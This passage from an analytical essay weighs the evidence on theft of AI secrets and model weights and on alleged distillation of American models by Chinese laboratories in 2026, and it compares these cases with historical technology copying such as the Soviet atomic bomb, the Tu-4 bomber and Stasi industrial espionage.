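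The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus and on three firms linked to it. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money, but MiraclePlus denies this, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI have nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

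The case is weaker evidence of a Chinese state campaign than it appeared in American accounts from before August. Mahmood wrote in April that Ding had worked with Chinese intelligence officers. The judge has since found insufficient evidence even for the much weaker claim that Ding knew the Chinese government would benefit. But Ding did apply to a Chinese government-backed programme that recruits technical talent, so the state was at least a possible source of money.

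The case also does not show that the secrets helped anyone catch up. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training models, but no source links it to a frontier model. Much of what Ding took explained how to run very large numbers of advanced chips, which is of limited use to a company that cannot get them. In his own pitch, Ding talked about adapting the system to "China's national conditions". Cluster designs also become outdated as new chips arrive, though general lessons about running a large cluster may last longer.

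Stolen methods can be more valuable than these were. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a thief who steals a better training method can use it on every later model, while one who steals a model gets only that model. They also offer a way to estimate the gain. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If this rate still holds, and a follower six months behind steals everything the leader has learned in that time, each of the follower's chips would do the work of about 1.7 chips. That is a large gain, but 80,000 Hours puts American AI compute at roughly 16 times China's. A follower would need four halvings, or 32 months of methods it did not already have, to make up for a gap of that size.

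An average like this hides occasional breakthroughs. One of RAND's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and makes it much more useful. Anyone who had stolen that method before it was published could have improved every language model they trained afterward.

### Taking the finished model

A thief who takes the weights can run the model immediately, adapt it to new purposes and, as Thiergart warns, remove its safety training. In the game of the previous section, the cost of copying and the delay would both fall almost to zero, but only for that model. The weights reveal some of the developer's methods, such as the model's design, but they don't include the training data, the record of failed experiments or the recipe for the next model. To keep up, the thief must do its own research or steal again.

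Whoever steals a model's weights also needs compute to run the model, and how much depends on the purpose. Serving millions of customers takes large data centres, but an intelligence service looking for flaws in a rival's software could manage with far fewer chips. A shortage of chips therefore protects the leader's sales better than its military advantage. A company could hardly sell a stolen model openly without revealing the theft, which is another reason to expect states to want weights more than companies do.

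The advantage from stealing a model lasts until the follower would have had an equally good one anyway. On dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. If that gap persists, stealing a model on launch day would put the thief about half a year ahead of where it would be by waiting. Stealing a model that its developer is still testing internally would give a longer lead.

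### How well the laboratories guard their weights

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the kind of attacker it can probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals who look for easy targets. SL3 should stop organised criminals and most disloyal employees. SL4 is meant to stop the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies, and SL5 is meant to stop the operations those agencies give top priority.

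No laboratory has published an independent rating of its security. In May 2025 Thiergart, who helps lead an effort to make SL5 possible, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that some were much worse. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them at about SL3. It gives no evidence for that rating, though it mentions that Anthropic has adopted at least one measure from SL4. Both estimates come from people who are campaigning for better security, but they are consistent with a statement by Amodei, who has an interest in Anthropic appearing secure. In 2023 he said "They would succeed" of a state that made stealing Anthropic's weights its top priority.

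Other publications from 2026 are consistent with a level of about SL3 at best. In August, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) listed 262 measures for reaching that level, which RAND thought a company could put in place in six to 12 months. RAND did not rate any company, but it would have had little reason to publish the guide if every company had already reached SL3. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues issued a first revision of a standard for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND argues that proven technology is enough to build an SL5 centre for running trained models. Such a centre would have limited outside connections, fixed software and few visitors, so it would suit a defence ministry better than a company with millions of customers.

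The essay lists several security lapses, including a hacker's access to OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and an unauthorised group's use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026. Both were serious, but being able to use a model through someone else's access does not mean having its weights. Mahmood says unnamed insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier weights, but gives no example. On this evidence, a determined state could probably steal a frontier model's weights, but it is unknown whether any has done so.

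### Why lithography and stealth are different

Arbel and Tokson point to stealth aircraft and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on chips. The leaders in both technologies have stayed ahead for decades. Arbel and Tokson argue that this lead rests on factories, enormous investment and tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people cannot fully write down. A rival with a complete set of drawings would still need suppliers able to make every part precisely enough, and those suppliers would have to learn by trial and error.

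Schneider and Mittelsteadt, writing in 2023, saw the same difference within China. Chinese companies had struggled to turn blueprints into a commercial jet despite generous state support, but they competed with anyone in chip design and social media, where engineers can build directly on foreign work.

A trained model is far easier to copy than a lithography machine, because it is a file that costs almost nothing to duplicate and every copy works as well as the original. Training methods lie in between. Some can be explained in a few sentences, but others take tens of thousands of lines of code, and keeping a huge cluster running probably takes hands-on practice, as running a factory does. Ding was offering investors that kind of experience as well as documents.

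AI resembles lithography most in its hardware. A rival that steals a model still needs a data centre to run it in, and making the best chips requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography. In leaked remarks to investors, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Arbel and Tokson think that o1 shifted the contest from hardware towards methods, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. But hardware still seems to hold DeepSeek back, judging by Liang's figures from almost two years later.

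But a follower that can't make advanced chips may still be able to use them. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. He speaks for one of the accusers, but if he is right, a follower can also get around a lead in hardware, though more slowly and at a higher price than a lead in methods. The size of the gap suggests that knowledge spreads much faster than hardware. If frontier AI were as hard to copy as a lithography machine, a country with a sixteenth of its rival's compute would probably be years behind rather than six and a half months.

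## Distillation: training on a rival model's answers

A follower that distils a leader's model turns each prompt and the model's reply into a training example. The follower's own model, called the student, learns to predict the reply one short piece of text at a time. If the reply includes the reasoning behind the answer, the student learns to predict that too.

The stronger model, the teacher, can also write practice tasks, mark the student's attempts, or tidy up data that the follower already has. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open language model Olmo 3, considers most distillation harmless data processing, like this tidying. He wrote about it in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his Interconnects response to Anthropic's accusations of February 2026.

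Training on a model's answers is cheaper than paying people to write them. Firms such as Scale and Mercor earn billions of dollars by hiring experts in mathematics, medicine or finance to solve tasks and write down their reasoning for American laboratories. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, calls this distilling from humans. He suspects that Chinese laboratories learn from models because it is vastly cheaper, which is also why his own company, Zyphra, does it.

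Distilling one narrow skill can cost very little. In *StepGap* (2026), researchers had a larger system check 1,000 steps of reasoning for missing evidence, then trained a small model on its verdicts. They paid $8 in fees and used one chip for two hours, and the small model kept 87% of the larger system's score. However, it learned only that skill, and a general model needs many.

A laboratory short of chips has another reason to distil. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, because the teacher model's owner supplies the chips and the laboratory pays only for what it uses.

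In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses its Chinese rivals of such attacks but accepts the common practice of distilling one's own models. A model made this way may overtake the larger one it learned from. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of that lead to training on the output of unreleased versions of Opus.

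### What passes to the student

In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on worked solutions by three American models. They tested it on the mathematics problems in GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). For comparison, they also trained it on questions with answers but no working.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
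|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Bare answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's solutions | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's solutions | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's solutions | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On the school problems, training on worked solutions raised the student's score from almost zero to more than half marks. On the competition problems, it added at most about five points beyond the gain from training on answers alone, and less than one point when Gemini was the teacher. Perhaps the student could already do most of the arithmetic in the easier problems and only needed to learn to work step by step. That would explain why such cheap training helped so much on those problems and so little on the competition problems, which require other skills too.

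Within a single task, a student model also picks up some of its teacher's traits more fully than others. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained a very small model to imitate a larger one's summaries, then measured how much of the original gap between the two it had closed. It closed 92% of the gap in summary length but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source text. A student can evidently resemble its teacher on the surface well before it is as reliable.

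A stronger teacher usually helps, but not always. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) examines whether small student models learn more from a weaker teacher, whose reasoning may be easier for them to learn from. In some set-ups they did, but when one teacher was much better than the other at a task, its students performed better. On some tasks, at least one student performed worse after distillation than before.

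The best-known comparison comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reports that reinforcement learning alone raised the score of DeepSeek's large base model, V3, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a hard American school math competition. The resulting model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples.

DeepSeek then trained several small open-weight models on R1's output, using about 800,000 examples for the models from Alibaba's Qwen family. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek found that these distilled models did better than small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that two of the larger distilled models also beat OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and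 programming.

So a small model gained more from copying a strong teacher than from practising by itself. But the teacher was a large model that had reached its level by practising, and the small models had nothing to copy until it did. A laboratory that wants to match the frontier has to train a large model, so the small models' results are weak evidence of how close it could get by copying alone.

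Reinforcement learning also limits distillation because the model learns from its own attempts. Beren explains that another model's answers are less useful at this stage, because they don't come from the habits that need correcting. Copied examples help before reinforcement learning begins, since a model that never succeeds at a task has no successes to reinforce. Lambert adds that producing the attempts takes most of its compute, and the student model has to do that itself. In *How distillation is used today*, a later post written as natolambert, he concludes that distillation matters less than it did because laboratories now get more of a model's performance from reinforcement learning. Both men have trained models on other models' output, so they have some incentive to judge the practice mildly, but their technical point agrees with DeepSeek's results.

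### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI made the year's first accusation on 12 February, in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of OpenAI and other American laboratories, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that DeepSeek was using distillation to train R1's successor and that DeepSeek's methods were becoming harder to detect.

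On 23 February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. DeepSeek used some of its exchanges to have Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others to have it mark answers or find inoffensive ways of replying to questions about Chinese politics. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

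Anthropic says it identified each laboratory with high confidence, in some cases by tracing accounts to particular employees. Outsiders can't check this, because the post describes the evidence without reproducing it. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the claim, since it supports American restrictions on chip exports and argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them.

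By April, the complaint had spread to other AI companies and the White House. Mahmood told a congressional hearing that month that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign actors and singled out China. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, he warned that these actors could sell products that appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This is a narrower claim than saying the copies are as good overall.

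Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a Fortune headline placed it level with Anthropic's best model (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Six days later Kratsios said on X, without offering public proof, that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 in developing K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*).

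The broadest accusation came on 8 September from three American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Knowing about the distillation is much less than directing it, so even the agencies' account is not evidence of a state policy to wait and copy.

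### China's denial and counter-claim

Moonshot replied to Kratsios that the 37 days between Fable 5 and K3 were too few to train a model of this class, according to the blogger ignacyr in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. The Straits Times reports in *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* that the company declined to comment when the agencies repeated the charge in September.

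China's commerce ministry replied to the agencies within a day. It called their claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the claims as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports the ministry's statement. The ministry is right about the technique, but that doesn't answer the charge of fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use.

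In July Beijing had also accused American AI firms of training their models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). At least one American company has done this. The start-up Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by Sequoia, an American investment firm. Sequoia stresses that this was legal, because Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights.

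### Whether the dates fit

The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek can't have trained the original R1 on them.

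The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek kept using both names. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the May version of R1, and V3.2 could have drawn on all twelve. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 weren't publicly available by the middle of 2025, which puts them outside the agencies' own period, so either the period or the list must be wrong.

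The list also omits o1, the obvious model to copy in late 2024 for teaching a model to reason. The only models on it that certainly predate R1 are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models. Their text could have improved DeepSeek's base model, but the list is not evidence that the original R1 learned to reason from an American model.

Moonshot's list also has odd entries, including GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and would have been of little use to a Chinese laboratory in 2025, and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These slips make the lists a poor guide to which models were trained on which others' answers, but they don't refute the main charge, for which Anthropic had already given more specific evidence about three of the companies.

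Moonshot's defence of K3 is partly right. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. Microsoft spent 38 days on the base training of MAI-Base-2 alone, and K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model at its release, so Fable is very unlikely to have contributed to K3's base model. But fine-tuning comes later and can use data collected a few weeks before release. MiniMax's change of target shows that a laboratory can start collecting data from a new model within a day.

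Lambert still thinks that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because a lab must do months of work after the first round of fine-tuning on copied examples. In *On Kimi K3*, the American AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Moonshot clearly distilled Claude and that much of the distilled material likely came from Fable. He adds that distillation is "nothing close to the whole story", and that K3 may perform no better than expected for its size. An early, unofficial score on Epoch AI's capabilities index put K3 in line with the trend of earlier Chinese models, without a sudden jump that Fable might explain.

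The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data. They and Lambert could both be right, because a laboratory can collect a lot of data in five weeks without having time to make much use of it. The benefit would then come in Moonshot's next model.

### Traces of Claude and ChatGPT

Some independent evidence suggests that Chinese models were trained on a good deal of American models' output. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (January 2025) reported a test that tried to trick models into contradicting their own identity. Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers most often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost none, as did one Chinese model, ByteDance's Doubao. A year later, users noticed that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

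Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, of writing style, in *Frontier models need only one text*. They had 34 models from 11 laboratories write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked frontier models to name the laboratory behind each text. The best two correctly identified the laboratory for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of the rest. They usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's and that of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's. The researchers suggest distillation only as a possible reason.

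This resemblance is better evidence than a model giving the wrong name, because a student model can be trained to say the right name and still write like its teacher. It does not show how Claude's text reached K3. The text could have come from the web, much of which is now AI-written, but the web would have to contain a lot of Claude's writing to explain why K3 resembles one company's model in particular. The resemblance also does not show how much ability K3 gained along with the style, and the experiment with summaries suggests that style is easier to pick up than ability.

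### How much of the performance comes from distillation

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese development. Lambert estimates that Anthropic's figures for Moonshot and MiniMax come to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens, and he thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. The two companies therefore took enough to noticeably improve their models' further training.

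For DeepSeek, the same assumption gives 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, less than a fifth of Olmo's set. Lambert expected this to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He may have dismissed it too quickly, since DeepSeek needed only a few thousand examples to make R1's reasoning readable. Anthropic could also count only what it detected on its own service. But if a few examples can have a large effect and many can have little, the number of examples can't establish what the agencies infer from it.

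Several analysts who accept that the distillation took place think it explains only part of the result. Even Fedasiuk writes that stopping it would slow Chinese progress without ending it, and he credits Moonshot with independently developing a way to make many AI agents work together. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* calls distillation "likely only a partial factor", because it has limits and because Chinese laboratories publish innovations that American AI leaders recognise as real. K3 also has a new design that processes long inputs with less memory. Its engineers could not have copied this from Claude's answers, because a model's answers reveal nothing about its design.

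How much a laboratory relies on distillation probably depends on what other resources it has. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback and would affect independent start-ups most. Large companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos. If so, the agencies' single verdict on six companies is too sweeping and fits Moonshot and MiniMax better than Alibaba.

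Nobody has published a measured share. After K3's release, the independent researcher Gavin Leech offered a rough personal estimate. The newsletter post *America First*, which cites it, doubts that he would be very confident in it and lists the share among statistics that somebody ought to collect. Measuring it properly would require training the same model with and without the copied data and comparing the results. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models. DeepSeek came closest with its reinforcement learning on V3 alone, though V3 had already been trained on AI-written text from the web.

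The agencies may have secret evidence that would settle the matter. The public evidence supports the word "core" if it means that some of these companies distil routinely and at an important stage of training, but not if it means that most of their models' ability comes from American models. What is known about reinforcement learning counts against that second meaning.

The difference affects whether a laboratory that distils can ever take the lead. National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* reports that on the day the advisory appeared, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "The Chinese distil our models, and they can never get ahead of us". He would be broadly right about a laboratory that only imitated. A laboratory that uses copied answers to begin reinforcement learning isn't limited to the teacher's level, because it rewards its model for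 solving the problem, not for agreeing with the teacher. Lambert thinks Chinese models are unlikely to overtake the American frontier this way, but he doesn't rule it out, because Sonnet once overtook Opus. A Chinese laboratory that tried would need a great deal of compute for its model's own attempts at problems, and copying Claude's answers wouldn't provide that compute.

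## Earlier cases of states that copied a rival's technology

Some states that copied a rival's technology later overtook it, contrary to Bessent's claim that a copier never gets ahead. In 1905, Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-made warships. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes how Japan bought foreign ships, tested them exhaustively and improved on them. By 1913 it was commissioning battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. East Germany stole Western electronics for twenty years but ended further behind than when it started.

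### The ironclad and the Dreadnought

In the middle of the nineteenth century Britain had the largest navy in the world, so it had the most to lose from an invention that made existing warships obsolete. Steam power had already narrowed its lead over France. Britain had about 70 sailing ships of the line, the heaviest warships of the day, and France had about 35. Britain's lead in steam-powered ships of the line was only 16 to 13 in 1855 and 58 to 49 in 1860, according to StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870*.

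In a memorandum of June 1858, Sir Baldwin Walker, who ran the British navy's shipbuilding as Surveyor, argued that it was not in Britain's interest to introduce a costly new class of warship until a foreign power forced it to. Once that happened, he wrote, Britain had to follow "without a moment's delay". He wrote this because France had just forced Britain's hand. According to Sondhaus's *Ironclad Revolution*, the French designer Dupuy de Lôme completed plans for the Gloire, a seagoing frigate protected by iron plates, in November 1857. Construction began at Toulon in March 1858, and Napoleon III authorised five more ships of the type. Breemer's *The Great Race* describes an 1858 Admiralty review that identified two French threats, one familiar and already out of date, the other new.

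Britain copied the idea of an armoured seagoing ship from the French Gloire. It did not need the French plans, because it had more iron shipbuilders and engine makers than France. Walker consulted private builders of iron ships as well as the royal dockyards, and the British answer, HMS Warrior, had an iron hull, while the Gloire had a wooden hull under its armour. Work on the Warrior began 14 months after work on the Gloire, and it entered service about a year after the French ship. The Warrior was faster and roughly 60% heavier.

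The Warrior cost more than the Gloire, so waiting did not make it cheap. Waiting helped Britain by keeping its wooden fleet useful for as long as possible. The invented game does not include this benefit. A navy with a large old fleet may lose by being first, which gives it a reason to wait even when copying saves no money.

Walker's policy left room for research. The navy had experimented with iron hulls since the 1840s, which is partly why it could respond so quickly, and it kept correcting its designs afterwards. *Policy Pitfalls of Great Britain's Early Ironclads* describes how Walker's later Valiant class took account of public and professional criticism of the Warrior. The article also cites the historian Paul Kennedy's view that Britain owed its success in those years as much to other European nations' reluctance to fight as to its navy. For about a year France had a seagoing ironclad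 in service and Britain did not, but this had no consequences. The same policy would have been riskier against an enemy ready to use a short advantage.

In 1906 Britain introduced a new kind of battleship instead of waiting to copy a rival's. HMS Dreadnought carried ten heavy guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every older battleship less valuable, and Britain had the most. Germany lost less and could now compete in a new class where Britain was only one ship ahead.

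Leading still made sense for Britain because by then several countries, including Japan and the United States, were working on all-big-gun ships of their own. If Britain had waited, its older battleships would have lost their value a little later anyway, and another country would have had the first of the new ships. In 1858, by contrast, Walker had faced only one rival, which had a weaker shipbuilding industry.

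Germany commissioned its first dreadnought, the Nassau, in October 1909, just under three years after the British ship. Gilli and Gilli treat this as a rapid success, which it was in guns and armour, but the Nassau still had piston engines, and German battleships did not get turbines until 1912. By the outbreak of war in 1914, Britain had about three dreadnought battleships for every two German ones. Britain had lost its lead in older ships by introducing the dreadnought, but it had the yards and the money to build a new lead.

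### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The bomb was a close copy of the plutonium weapon that destroyed Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American project at Los Alamos, had passed a detailed description of the weapon to Soviet intelligence in 1945.

Estimates of the time this saved vary. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and three other spies had together saved the Soviet Union 18 months "as a minimum". The historian David Holloway, who had access to Soviet sources, thought in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the country could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, so they saved it two or three years at most. Comparing the date of the test with the CIA's forecast gives a larger figure. In the summer of 1949 the CIA's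 most probable date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, nearly four years too late. That gap includes the CIA's errors about Soviet science and industry, so it is a poor measure of what the spies contributed.

Spying may also have saved the Soviet Union less time than this. The bomb design required plutonium, and making plutonium took a reactor loaded with many tonnes of uranium, which the country was desperately short of in 1945. Soviet troops found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the project, later reckoned that this find had saved about a year. If he was right, it saved nearly as much time as the low estimates attribute to the spies. And if the uranium supply limited the project's pace throughout, some of the stolen information only let the designers finish earlier and then wait for plutonium.

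Soviet physicists already knew enough to understand and check what Fuchs sent. They had discovered spontaneous fission in 1940, and Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton had published on nuclear chain reactions before the war. The physicists checked Fuchs's material because the political leadership suspected that some of it might be planted. The checking took time, but through it the scientists learned the physics for themselves.

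Soviet scientists continued working on their own designs while they copied the American bomb. By 1949 they had one that was lighter than the copy and almost twice as powerful, and they tested it in 1951. The leadership had put the American design first because it was known to work, and a failed test would have been dangerous for everyone involved. In 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a thermonuclear device of its own design. Copying had sped up the first bomb without committing the Soviet Union to American designs for later ones.

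### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan and Manchuria. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to drop its own plan for a heavy bomber and copy the B-29 as exactly as possible.

Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, measured and drew every part, and sent the drawings to hundreds of factories and institutes. The original's aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch, but Soviet mills rolled metric thicknesses, so the engineers had to recalculate strength and weight part by part. The engines were the hardest component, but also the one the Soviets already had the most experience with. They used a Soviet type from a bureau that had started out building American Wright engines under licence before the war.

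The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of Boeing's B-29, first flew in May 1947, 23 months after it was ordered. Boeing had taken about two years from the order for B-29 prototypes to the first flight, so having a finished aircraft to copy saved the Soviet engineers little time on this step. But copying spared them the risk of a failed design and the years the Soviet aircraft industry would have needed to learn by itself how to make pressurised cabins and remote-controlled gun turrets. Soviet factories built more than 800 Tu-4s, and in 1951 one of these aircraft made the first Soviet air drop of an atomic bomb.

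By then jets were making the aircraft, a first-rate bomber in 1944, vulnerable. In the same month, October 1951, Soviet-built MiG-15s over Korea inflicted such losses on American B-29s that the bombers switched to flying by night.

Yet it is hard to call the Tu-4 a failure, because its suppliers learned to make new alloys, instruments and electrical systems. Tupolev's bureau used that experience in its own aircraft, including the Tu-16 jet bomber and the Tu-95 long-range turboprop. Both first flew in 1952, and Russia still flies the Tu-95. Stalin's order interrupted the bureau's own design work for a few years but left it better equipped to resume.

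### The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of small to large computers that could all run the same programs, so a customer could move to a bigger machine without rewriting anything. Soviet institutes at the time were producing several lines of computers that could not run each other's programs, and few came with much software.

In 1969 the Soviet government decided that it and its allies would build a common family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360. They wanted the software more than the hardware. A Soviet machine that used the same instruction set could run programs that IBM and its customers had spent years and a great deal of money writing. Several leading Soviet designers objected, including Sergei Lebedev, whose BESM-6 of 1967 drew little on American models. Some of the objectors preferred to cooperate openly with the British company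 ICL.

The first machines in the Soviet series modelled on IBM's System/360 reached users in about 1972, two years after IBM had announced the 360's successor, the System/370. A second Soviet series, modelled on the 370, followed in the late 1970s, again with a delay of around seven or eight years.

Critics of the decision take that repetition as evidence that it kept the lag from shrinking. A copier of this kind cannot begin until the original is on sale, and then needs years to work out how the machine works and to manufacture it. Meanwhile, it trains its engineers to interpret other people's designs. It also can't easily change course, because every program its customers acquire is another reason to stay compatible. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) argues more broadly that what the Soviet Union took from the West often led to technical dead ends.

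But the delay had other causes. Soviet factories struggled to make reliable chips, disk drives and printers, and a computer of Soviet design would have depended on the same factories. Some original design work also continued. Factories kept making the BESM-6 into the 1980s, and Lebedev's former institute developed a new line, the Elbrus, for the armed forces. Without the copied family, Soviet users might have had better machines, or just more machines that could not exchange programs. The critics are probably right that the policy could never have closed the gap, but it is much harder to show that the gap would have been narrower without it.

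### East German espionage, measured

Famous cases are a biased sample because people remember the copies that conspicuously succeeded or failed. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) avoids this bias by looking at everything a state stole. It uses the records of the Stasi, the East German ministry that ran both the secret police and foreign espionage. The Stasi's register of scientific and technical intelligence survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck.

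The register lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, most of whom delivered very little. For each item the Stasi noted the date, the source and a few keywords, which the two economists used to assign it to one or more of 16 industries. They then compared this flow with the gap in total factor productivity, meaning how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. In the working paper that preceded the article, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) estimate a relation that in simplified form is

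change in the gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received over the last three years ÷ output) + other influences.

The other influences include patents, the initial gap, and anything peculiar to an industry or a year. A negative ρ means that industries that received more stolen information later caught up faster. The estimate of ρ was -0.049, with stolen information measured in items per million euros of output. An industry that received one standard deviation more stolen information, or 1.4 items per million euros, narrowed its gap by about 7% over three years.

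This correlation could be misleading, because the Stasi might have spied hardest where East Germany was about to catch up anyway. To test for this, the economists looked only at information from informants already in place in 1970, whom the Stasi could not have recruited with later trends in mind. They also looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave a larger effect than the basic estimate. In a further check, the stolen information could not explain how 18 other Western countries gained on West Germany in the same industries, as expected if the spying itself had helped East Germany catch up.

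The published article concludes that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper put East German industry at roughly 35% of the Western level in 1989, so by the article's estimate espionage accounted for about five of those 35 points. The working paper's own estimate of the effect was only about 6%. The estimate more than doubled between draft and publication, so it depends a good deal on method, but in both versions espionage helped and left most of the gap.

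Espionage helped East German industries most when they were already close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases where an industry was closest, the estimated effect of each item of intelligence was six times as large as in the third quarter. In the quarter furthest behind, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This is an example of absorptive capacity, since engineers must nearly understand a process before they can use a document about it. Most of the benefit also seems to have come from the few items that the Stasi rated "very valuable". That result is somewhat uncertain, because the lowest-rated items also appeared to help, while the large middle group did not.

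About two thirds of the stolen items that could be matched to an industry concerned computers and electronics. By 1970 East German experts had reverse-engineered more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360. West German productivity in the sector still rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, though the working paper estimates that it would have reached 6.6 times without espionage.

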